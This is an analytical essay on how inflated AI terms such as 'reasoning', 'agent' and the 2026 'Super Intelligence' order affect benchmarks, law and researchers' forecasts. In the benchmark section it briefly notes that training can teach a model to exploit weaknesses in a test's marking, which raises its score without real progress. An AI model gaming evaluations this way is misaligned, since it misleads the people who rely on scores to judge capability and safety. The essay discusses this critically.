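*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure these extrapolated horizons, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Still, one would expect a large gap if real work is messier than a benchmark. Reporting results as task lengths makes the gap easier to discover, because a company can time its own tasks and compare.

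### When a badly named test still tracks progress

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a test doesn't need a perfect name to be useful. If newer models keep doing better on a wide range of tests, something is improving, whatever we call it. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check than programming and mathematics.

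Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models in much the same order, which weakens the case for giving them separate names. But tests that agree so closely are unlikely to be measuring noise, so a model that does better on most of them is probably more capable. That is enough for someone choosing between two general-purpose models, but not for someone who wants to know whether a new training method improved reasoning or just taught the model more facts.

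A flawed test can still track progress if its flaws stay the same. If τ-bench gives two agents the same undeserved credit, the difference between their scores is still real. But the flaws often change. Changes to websites break more of OSWorld's tasks over time, which lowers scores although the agents are no worse. As test questions spread into training data, scores rise, though the models may be no better at new questions. Training can also teach a model to exploit a weakness in the marking, which raises its score just as real progress would.

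Mislabeled scores can mislead readers more about safety than about reasoning. If a "reasoning" score really reflects general capability, readers will be wrong about which ability improved but right that the model is better, whereas if an "alignment" score does, they may be wrong about whether the model is safer at all. In Ren and colleagues' results, the models that did best on TruthfulQA tended to be more capable, and the more capable models knew more that would help someone make a biological weapon.

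## Effects on laws and policy documents

Unlike a researcher, a company can't ignore a definition it dislikes if that definition is in a statute. Laws usually define their terms near the beginning and then attach duties to them. A company whose product falls outside the definition has none of those duties, even if the product does a lot of harm.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in December 2026 that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so whoever defines "advanced" would decide which companies need approval.

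### Definitions by function and by likeness to people

American law defines AI both by its function, meaning what a system does with its inputs, and by its likeness to people. The functional definition, in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A defence spending act from 2018 gives five alternative definitions, one of which covers systems designed to "think or act like a human". Another covers systems designed to act rationally, such as an "intelligent software agent" that uses reasoning, but the act defines neither "agent" nor "reasoning".

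A definition based on likeness to people is hard to apply because it depends on the kind of likeness meant. A bank's program for estimating whether applicants will repay a loan acts like a human in that it does a job loan officers used to do. But it works by adding up weighted numbers, which is not how most loan officers would describe their thinking. The bank could advertise a program that "reasons like an experienced loan officer" and then assure a regulator that it only does arithmetic. This would be glosslighting with an unusual motive, since the bank would retreat to the technical sense to avoid a duty. Under a functional definition, the program's classification does not depend on how the bank describes it.

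P. M. Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and reviewed policy documents for *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020). The researchers favoured definitions based on technical function, while the policy documents tended to define AI by comparing it with human thinking or behaviour. Krafft and colleagues pointed out that functional definitions include more of the technology already in use, whereas definitions based on human likeness best fit hypothetical future systems. They worried that policymakers would focus on future systems and neglect problems with existing ones.

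The gap that Krafft and colleagues found has since narrowed. Section 9401(3), which became law in January 2021, closely follows wording that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The European Union based its own definition on a later OECD version. AI systems now hold conversations and prove theorems, so a definition based on likeness to humans would include some of the most important systems in use. It would probably still miss programs like the bank's, which were the kind Krafft and colleagues worried about.

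### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order applies to official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Where it applies, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, according to the text quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that tracks the change. Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants.

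Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the new name as an existing term of art, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Under the order, however, "Super Intelligence" covers exactly the technologies that 9401(3) calls artificial intelligence. This is a clear case of terminology inflation, because a system that only makes predictions or recommendations now qualifies for a name that used to require outdoing the best human minds in nearly every field.

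The administration gave its reasons for the new name, whereas the motives behind most inflated terms have to be guessed. Trump had told the United Nations the week before that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). A White House fact sheet added that the old name implied the tools merely copy human thinking. According to the order, today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the old term, and the new one better captures their promise. Politico reporters described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*).

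The order would have been much easier to defend if it had kept "AI" as the general term and reserved "Super Intelligence" for systems better than human experts. The administration has a point about the best systems. A program that proves a conjecture mathematicians had failed to prove for decades is doing more than copying, and "artificial intelligence" was itself partly a fundraising name. But the order renames all AI systems, including spam filters.

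Trump asked followers on the social network Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" received 65% of more than 50,000 votes. "Artificial intelligence" was not an option. According to Stanciuc, the order cites no other consultation.

The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to consider. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the proposal must also address possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes. The proposal was due on 28 November, but no definition appears to have become public by 6 December. Kratsios only had to send it to the president, so he may have met the deadline without publishing it.

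On the day of the deadline, Trump criticised a television presenter in a post for saying "artificial intelligence" and wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC, would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory. Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) points out that the SEC regulates financial markets and has little or no power over broadcasters, and that it wasn't clear how the agency could require anyone to use the term. If the SEC did require it in company filings, companies would be using a term with no settled permanent legal meaning. By contrast, the SEC's own advisory committee had wanted to require companies to define "AI".

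### How a credit-scoring model becomes "Super Intelligence"

An ordinary credit-scoring model shows how little the order changes in law. Suppose a US bank estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.5 + 0.02i − 0.8m))),

where *i* is the applicant's annual income in thousands of dollars and *m* is the number of payments the applicant missed last year. The bank found the three numbers in the formula by fitting it to old loans, a technique called logistic regression that statisticians have used for decades. It lends only if *P* is at least 80%. An applicant who earns $50,000 and missed two payments gets 1.5 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.9 inside the brackets, which gives a probability of 71%, so the bank refuses the loan.

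This model seems to meet every part of 9401(3). It runs on a machine, people chose its objective, and its prediction influences whether somebody gets a loan. Under the U.S. Code, AI systems also use inputs to "perceive" environments, turn these perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. Reading an application form is perceiving only in a weak sense, but the definition doesn't require more. Fitting the formula to old loans is automated analysis, and the options are to lend or refuse.

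The bank's formula therefore counted as artificial intelligence on 28 September, and two days later a federal agency describing it in a new report had to call it "Super Intelligence". The bank's duties stayed the same. The order binds agencies, not banks, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 already required lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, whatever technology they use. The same applicant would have scored 92% with no missed payments, so the bank would presumably give the missed payments as its reason, as it would have before.

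A system's name may change how people react to its decisions. An applicant who reads that Super Intelligence rated the loan too risky might be less likely to dispute the decision than one who reads that a formula with two inputs did. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Two names in use at once

The day after Trump signed the order, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed one that contradicts it. California's agencies will go on writing "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" Washington adopts. A company that sells the same program to California and federal agencies may now have to call it AI in the state documents and SI in the federal ones.

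Dickey, a lawyer who advises on AI, thinks the practical difficulty for organisations is managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems only in some settings. The law firm Wiley (2026) also warns clients, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and international industry standards. As long as AI and super intelligence (SI) have the same definition, this mostly makes extra work for lawyers. It would matter more if Congress defined SI more broadly or narrowly than AI had been defined, because anyone reading a document from late 2026 would then have to work out which systems its author meant.

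The order set no date for agencies to switch, and they did not all do so at once. On 2 October the White House's home page still included a promise to "Lead the World in AI". On the government's AI.gov site, "AI" appeared 45 times and "Super Intelligence" did not appear. By the end of the month, AI.gov had become "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI", according to Inside the Suits.

Two months after the order, Giella reported in Newsweek that officials had mostly complied but that both terms still appeared on the websites of major departments. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its AI supply chain initiative, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down the page. Half of the 12 projects listed in an Energy Department announcement about awards for Super Intelligence had "AI" in their names. Some of this is hard to avoid, since a project whose acronym includes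 the A of "AI" can't easily be renamed.

The White House also applied the new name to earlier policies. Its fact sheet refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the order, and to the previous administration's "SI policies". A historian who searches for these policies under the new name may not find them, because they were originally called AI policies.

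Private companies don't have to use the new term (The Korea Times, *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026), although in October Trump called people who keep using the old one "THE ENEMY", without specifying any consequences. Some executives used the new term anyway. The day after the order, Michael Dell, who runs the computer maker Dell, headed a post about a product "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence". Dell loses nothing by using the term, and it makes a server sound more impressive.

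People who need "superintelligence" in its older sense probably have the most to lose. A week before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Readers used to the federal government's vocabulary could now think the ban covers a bank's credit formula. Judges could probably still interpret the ban, since a statute can define its own terms, but voters hear the slogan without the definition. Researchers who worry about catastrophe complained of a similar problem when companies began to call chatbots "aligned".

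Representative Ted Lieu of California has proposed a sensible rule that Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it meant a frontier model "close to", or already at, the "high bar of super intelligence". This would keep the term useful for describing the systems that Sanders wants to ban and the administration wants to celebrate.

### "Reasoning" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches far heavier duties to its definition of AI than 9401(3) does. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after release, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Nearly any program turns inputs into outputs, so the definition relies mainly on the word "infers" to separate AI systems from other software.

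According to a recital in the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". These are alternatives, so a system that learns from data can qualify as AI without reasoning. In practice, this means that a company's duties under the Act don't depend on whether its language model really reasons or is sold as a "reasoning model". The recital also names "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", such as programs that draw conclusions from encoded facts. "Reasoning" describes these well, so European law uses the word in something close to the sense it had for theorem provers.

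"Basic data processing" is harder to interpret. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. In Europe, these duties would apply to the bank's formula only if it is an AI system. In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines that place some uses of linear and logistic regression outside the definition on the grounds that they don't go beyond basic data processing. The passage can be read as exempting the bank's formula, or as exempting only regression that speeds up older optimisation methods.

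Suppose a rival bank uses a neural network instead of the formula, and it also gives the applicant a 71% chance of repaying. The applicant gets the same refusal, but on the first reading only the rival has to meet the high-risk duties. There is a case for treating the two banks differently, since a formula with two inputs is much easier to inspect. But doing so also rewards a lender for choosing a technique outside the definition, even a less accurate one.

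The table applies four definitions to three systems. The third column uses only the 2018 defence act's clause about likeness to people, and the fourth uses the sense of "superintelligence" that was current before the order.

| System | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), now also "Super Intelligence" | EU AI Act | "Think or act like a human" | Older sense of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical thermostat | No | No | No | No |
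| Credit-scoring formula | Yes | Disputed | Probably not | No |
| Personal agent of 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |

A thermostat, which textbooks count as an agent, doesn't meet the definition of artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) because it doesn't build a model from what it senses. It might have met the definition if the statute had stopped after its first sentence.

### Official definitions of agents

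Governments have begun to describe agents, though mostly in documents that carry no penalties. The EU AI Act as adopted does not define "agent". Software sold as an agent falls under the Act if it meets the definition of an AI system, and the duties that apply then depend mainly on what people use it for. The definition's closest reference to agents is the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which sets no minimum that would separate an agent from a chatbot.

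In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards institute NIST, asked the public how to make AI agents more secure. It described them as systems that can take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems or environments. The same month, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI. In announcing it, the authority used another disputed term to distinguish agents from earlier AI, saying they can "reason and take actions" to complete tasks for users.

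These descriptions differ on some of the same borderline systems as researchers' definitions do. A chatbot that searches the web until it finds a good restaurant takes actions to complete a task, so it seems to be an agent under Singapore's description. Whether it qualifies under the American one is less clear, because reading web pages hardly affects anything. If the chatbot also books the table, it qualifies under both.

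The disagreement has done little harm so far, because neither document imposes duties on whatever counts as an agent. The word also matters little in Trump's order on security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which tells prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI. The order mentions "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data", but the crime is the unlawful access, so a defendant would gain nothing by proving that the software was only a chatbot.

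Loose use of the word "agent" could do more harm when the government is the customer. Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a research programme, calls for it to "create AI agents to test new hypotheses" (Federal Register, 2025). If a contract for such work requires only "agents", a supplier could deliver a fixed sequence of prompts and still claim to have met it. Officials can avoid this by specifying what the software must do without help, such as choosing the next experiment after one fails.

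### The case for broad terms

People who draft laws often choose broad terms on purpose because AI changes faster than statutes do. Section 9401(3) is good evidence for this approach. Congress enacted it nearly two years before ChatGPT's release. President Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order on AI safety, Trump used it in an order on American AI dominance (Federal Register, 2025), and the "Super Intelligence" order also relies on it.

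The definition is out of date in one respect, because it mentions predictions, recommendations and decisions but not content, which is what most people now use AI to produce. Chatbots arguably fall under "predictions" because they predict the next word, and American officials have treated them as AI without difficulty, but the EU's drafters added "content" to be safe. The definition may also have lasted partly because little depends on it. Its chapter mainly sets up research programmes and committees, so companies have had less reason to fight over its limits than they have in Europe.

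Narrow definitions become outdated faster. Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a general-purpose model that could pose a serious security risk and had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The parameter threshold was easy to check, but it would have excluded a model with 8 billion parameters however dangerous it was, and developers keep making small models more capable.

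Against this, breadth makes it harder for companies to know whether a law applies to them. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 30% chance that a regulator will treat its formula as a high-risk AI system. Meeting the duties would cost €200,000, and the penalty for wrongly ignoring them would be €1 million. A lender that cares only about money complies if

p × F > C,

where *p* is the chance that the law applies, *F* is the penalty and *C* is the cost of complying. Here the expected penalty is €300,000, so the lender pays €200,000 to meet duties that it probably doesn't have. If its lawyers put the chance at 10%, the expected penalty falls to €100,000 and it ignores duties that may well be real. The figures are invented, but uncertain scope pushes companies towards both mistakes, and small companies can least afford the legal advice that would reduce it.

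Drafters can keep most of the benefit of a broad term, with fewer drawbacks, by making it only the first of two tests. The AI Act, for example, defines an AI system broadly but applies its heaviest duties only to listed uses, so whether a spam filter meets the definition matters little to its maker. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and lets the Commission change that figure without a new law. The arrangement fails only where a use is listed but it is unclear whether the technique meets the definition, as with the bank's formula. The Commission could fix that by stating whether regression-based credit scoring meets it.

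It may be better to leave a word as unsettled as "agent" out of the operative clause. A rule for software that can spend a customer's money without asking first would need no definition of "agent", and a vendor couldn't escape it by calling the product an assistant.

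## Effects on researchers' beliefs about progress

Researchers use words such as "reasoning" and "learning" every day, often for systems they built themselves. McDermott and Mitchell both thought that such names can mislead even the experts who use them. One of Mitchell's examples is David Silver, who led research on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and said that late in one match "AlphaGo thought it would win". Silver knew how the program estimated its chances, so if the word "thought" misled him, it did so by influencing what he expected the program to do next.

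A name can mislead the researcher who chose it about progress only if it suggests an ability the system may not have, the suggestion influences which hypotheses the researcher takes seriously, and the researcher leaves out the tests that could refute them. If someone runs those tests anyway, the name does little lasting harm.

"Reasoning trace", a common name for intermediate tokens, seems to have had some of these effects. It suggests that the text records how the model reached its answer, and Kambhampati and colleagues describe research that assumes this. DeepSeek treated longer text as a sign of learning to reason, while other researchers got models to write shorter text and celebrated that as learning to reason efficiently. Another team trained a model on records of the A* search algorithm and claimed that it became "more optimal" than A* because its records were shorter. But a shorter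 record shows a more efficient search only if the model searches by the steps it writes, and the experiment with swapped mazes showed that a model can find a path without doing so.

The weakest part of the claim is that researchers leave out the tests. Wei and colleagues tried replacing the steps with rows of dots in the same paper in which they chose the name "chain of thought". Kambhampati and colleagues mention a later study in which a major developer found that its models' answers were not always faithful to their text. They add that the result surprised people, which would suggest that the name had misled somebody, but they don't say who was surprised. The name "learning" could also have hidden a failure. Mitchell points out that people can usually apply what they have learned in a new context, while programs often can't. Researchers noticed this and created a subfield, transfer learning,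 to deal with it.

A name might still delay such tests, but the delay is hard to measure because nobody knows when researchers would have run them under a plainer name.

### Experiments that change only the wording

The most direct test of whether a word affects beliefs is to show people the same thing under different names. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) did this in two online experiments, reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. In the first, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model", and rated it with no other information about the system.

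People thought "artificial intelligence" more competent than an "algorithm", an "automated system" or "machine learning", and more human-like than most of the other terms. To measure how much the term mattered, one can compare how much ratings varied among people who saw the same term with how much they varied overall:

R² = 1 − (variation within terms / total variation).

The choice of term explained 18% of the variation in ratings of competence (R² = 0.18) and 14% in ratings of likeness to humans (R² = 0.14). It had a clear effect, but most of the variation came from other factors.

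The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, including predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. Although "AI" had sounded more competent in general, the term people saw made no significant difference to these ratings. On a five-point scale, no term differed from "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points, whereas ratings for identifying faces were 1.7 points higher than those for diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that asking for a comparison with humans weakened the effect, because people may have thought of every term as "not a human".

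In the second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In each version, a human manager or a system with one of six names either assigned Chris a maintenance job or evaluated Chris's performance. People trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model". The name didn't affect their answers to a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings for evaluating Chris but the least favourable for assigning the job. A more impressive name therefore doesn't reliably make people think better of a system.

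Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whole descriptions instead of single terms. They invented eight pairs of products and wrote two short pitches for each product. One pitch used human-like language, such as saying that the product knows or decides things, and the other avoided it. Each of the 954 participants saw one product in a pair with its human-like pitch and the other with its plain pitch, then chose between them.

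People chose the product with the human-like pitch in 2,544 of 4,985 cases (51%) when asked which they would trust for themselves, and also 51% of the time when asked which would give its users better output. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. If the choices were independent, the standard error for the first figure would be about 0.7 percentage points, so the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small average effect.

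The results differed somewhat between products. Human-like pitches did better for personal assistants and for systems that make recommendations. In the first of Inie and colleagues' two studies, words for thinking seemed to be responsible. In the second study, those words described other products and had no clear effect, but people still preferred human-like pitches for the personal assistants. So the type of product probably mattered more than the type of wording. The researchers also ran many comparisons, so one or two of the smaller effects could be due to chance.

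These experiments are good evidence about the public but weak evidence about AI researchers. Both teams recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and probably few of them were researchers. Inie and colleagues found that preferences didn't vary with how much people said they knew about computers, but knowing about computers is different from building language models. Expertise might help researchers judge a system by more than its name. But names could also affect researchers more, because they may use a name for years, whereas participants read it for only a few minutes.

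A better experiment would show AI researchers one of two versions of the same results, one using "reasoning trace" and the other "derivational trace", the neutral term that Kambhampati and colleagues prefer. The researchers would then predict the model's accuracy on a new task and choose the next experiment to run. If those who read "reasoning trace" predicted higher accuracy and were less likely to test whether the trace affected the model's answers, that would support McDermott's claim that such names mislead researchers. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

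### Similar milestones, very different dates

AI researchers have answered survey questions about similar milestones worded in different ways. The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley organisation that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports its October 2023 survey, which 2,778 authors from leading AI journals and conferences answered. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* listed the results as "coming soon" in 2025, and the 2023 results still seem to be the newest available.

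Some respondents said when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others said when machines would be able to do this for every *occupation*. Each gave three pairs of years and probabilities, to which Grace and colleagues fitted a curve *F*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that respondent *i* gives to the milestone arriving by year *t*. They then averaged the curves of all *n* respondents:

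F(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ(t).

The table shows the year in which this average reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier, but in all three surveys it was decades later.

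Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but the questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may have made it easier for them to imagine obstacles.

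The surveys also show how much the form of a question alone can change forecasts for the same milestone. Half the respondents gave the year by which the milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 50 years. In 2023 the first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

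Wording affects some answers less. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about the chance of human extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four ways. The median answer was 5% for three versions of the question and 10% for the fourth.

None of these questions compares an inflated term with a plain one, so they can't show that words like "reasoning" make researchers too optimistic. They do show that a change of wording can shift researchers' beliefs about distant progress by decades, which makes it more plausible that other words influence those beliefs too.

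Definitions can also change after a survey, without any respondent changing their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, cites the 69-year gap but describes the earlier milestone as machines that can "carry out most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. That is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. Someone who reads only the review will think researchers expected the easier milestone to take until 2047.

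Who answers a survey can matter nearly as much as how it is worded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that used essentially the same definition of machines that can do every task. Half of its respondents, many of them fairly new to AI work, expected such machines by 2030, 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts survey's date.

### Human-like language in research papers

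Surveys measure what researchers say they believe, but there are far more papers than survey answers. In 2024 Myra Cheng and colleagues published AnthroScore, a measure of how human-like the language about something is. It takes a sentence about, say, a model, replaces the words "the model" with a blank, and has a language model estimate which words would fit. The score is

A = log (P_human / P_nonhuman),

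where *P*_human is the total probability of pronouns such as "he" and "she", and *P*_nonhuman is the total probability of pronouns such as "it". A score of 0 means that both kinds are equally likely.

The measure depends on the whole sentence, so it needs no list of forbidden words. In an invented example, "___ decided to ignore the question", the blank might have a 60% chance of being "he" or "she" and a 10% chance of being "it", for a score of log 6, or about 1.8. In another, "___ has 8 billion parameters", the chances might be 1% and 50%, for a score of about −3.9.

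Cheng and colleagues applied AnthroScore to 15 years of research papers and found that anthropomorphic language increased steadily. It was most common in papers about language models, and news headlines used more of it than the papers they reported on. In computational linguistics, the increases coincided with major advances in neural networks.

Ibrahim and Cheng later analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common in work on language models and becoming more so. They also tried to connect these terms to research decisions by identifying five assumptions, including that models must reason in natural language and that tests designed for people are suitable for models. For each, they described an alternative they considered underexplored, such as letting a model do its intermediate work in a form other than words.

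Ibrahim and Cheng argue that language affects which hypotheses researchers choose, a link that word counts don't address. But their evidence is limited. The alternatives they cite come from existing research, so the usual vocabulary can't have deterred everyone. It is also hard to say how much attention an idea should have received. Researchers may prefer natural language for intermediate work because people can read it or because models learn from human writing, which are practical reasons that don't depend on imagining the model as a person.

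Describing a system in human terms doesn't prove that a researcher believes it is human-like. People say that a printer refuses to print without thinking that it has a will, and authors often use a term simply because their readers know it. Even critics of human-like language use it. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the comparison with people is misleading, yet they describe intermediate text as "mumbling", a word that normally suggests a person.

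Some of the increase since 2007 may come from programs doing more of the things that human verbs describe. Saying that a program "answered a follow-up question" would have been generous in 2007 but is now an ordinary description of a chatbot. AnthroScore would probably rate the sentence as human-like in either year. Neither study separates this effect from terminology inflation on a large scale.

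### Whether results explain beliefs better

Researchers may instead change their minds because of what systems do, regardless of the terms used to describe them. The AI Impacts surveys give this explanation good support. The questions about general progress stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, so a change in wording can't explain the shift in forecasts. The date by which respondents expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task moved 13 years closer, and the equivalent date for occupations moved 48 years closer. In the previous six years, the date for tasks had moved by only one year. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the new venues had similar opinions. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and publicity about it may have contributed to the shift as well as its abilities.

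Experts have also underestimated AI progress, which is the opposite of the mistake that inflated language would suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but recent results suggested that these forecasts were much too low. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts in a 2025 survey gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. OpenAI solved one in September 2026. These forecasts show no sign that years of talk about "reasoning" made the experts overrate AI.

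AI's rapid progress in mathematics in 2026 was a major reason that Dwarkesh Patel, a well-known commentator who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, came to expect faster AI progress. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The terminology had hardly changed in the meantime, since companies had been selling "reasoning models" for two years. Patel is one person and not an AI researcher, but Patel's explanation is more specific than most survey answers.

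Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why results ought to matter more than names:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will match the best researchers by 2030. Seeing a new proof that is six times as likely if this is true as if it is false should raise the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. A company would call its model a "reasoning model" either way, so the name should not change the odds.

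In practice, results and names are harder to separate because most results reach people with a name attached. If a rise in a benchmark score is only 1.2 times as likely when the belief is true as when it is false, it should move the same person from 20% to about 23%. But if the test's name leads them to think AI has become better at reasoning in general, they may treat the rise as three times as likely and move to about 43%. A computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture leaves less room for this mistake because mathematicians know what it proves. Generalizing from mathematics to every field still requires a further assumption, which the word "reasoning" could make seem safer than it is. There is no evidence that Patel relied on the word in this way.

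Anthropic's survey of its own staff and the US public is another test, since the two groups probably differ in how much technical vocabulary they hear. The survey polled 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff, but 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

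Staff and the public agree about present systems, which counts against the idea that staff overrate models because they work among people who say that models "think". Both groups could still be equally wrong, since advertising reaches the public as well. Vocabulary might also affect only expectations about the future, where there are fewer facts to check them against.

Experience is at least as good an explanation for the gap. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Staff also know more about the company's unreleased models. Although the two groups had different expectations about AI, Sacher and colleagues found that in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

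People who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join an AI company, and their income and shares may then give them a reason to keep expecting it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more sceptical than staff at leading AI companies that AI would set off explosive growth by improving itself. Both groups read many of the same papers and use much the same words, so vocabulary is unlikely to be the main reason they disagree.

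These explanations would be easier to separate if the same people answered the same questions before and after a major result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides the first half of such a comparison. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before most of the year's famous proofs, the institute asked its panel when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050. If the panel gives a much earlier date when it next answers the same question, the change won't be due to the wording.

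## Comparison with earlier AI hype cycles

The best-known wrong forecasts about AI are optimistic ones from earlier hype cycles, in which expectations and investment rose and then fell. Histories usually describe two "AI winters", in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, when funding and interest collapsed. Garvey (2018) points out in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that AI researchers wrote most of these histories, often from a narrowly American point of view.

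### A name for a summer workshop

The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest citation for "artificial intelligence" is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), four researchers requested funding for ten people to work for two months. They started from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one problem, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves.

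McCarthy later explained in *The Dartmouth Conference* (McCarthy, 1987) why he chose the name "artificial intelligence". He and Claude Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, which they called *Automata Studies* because Shannon wanted a modest title that didn't suggest machine intelligence. Many of the papers they received seemed pedestrian to McCarthy, so he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" with the workshop's name. He also wanted to keep clear of cybernetics, partly for personal reasons. Cyborg Anthropology's *History of the Term AI* quotes him as wanting to avoid having "to accept Norbert Wiener as a guru" or argue with Wiener.

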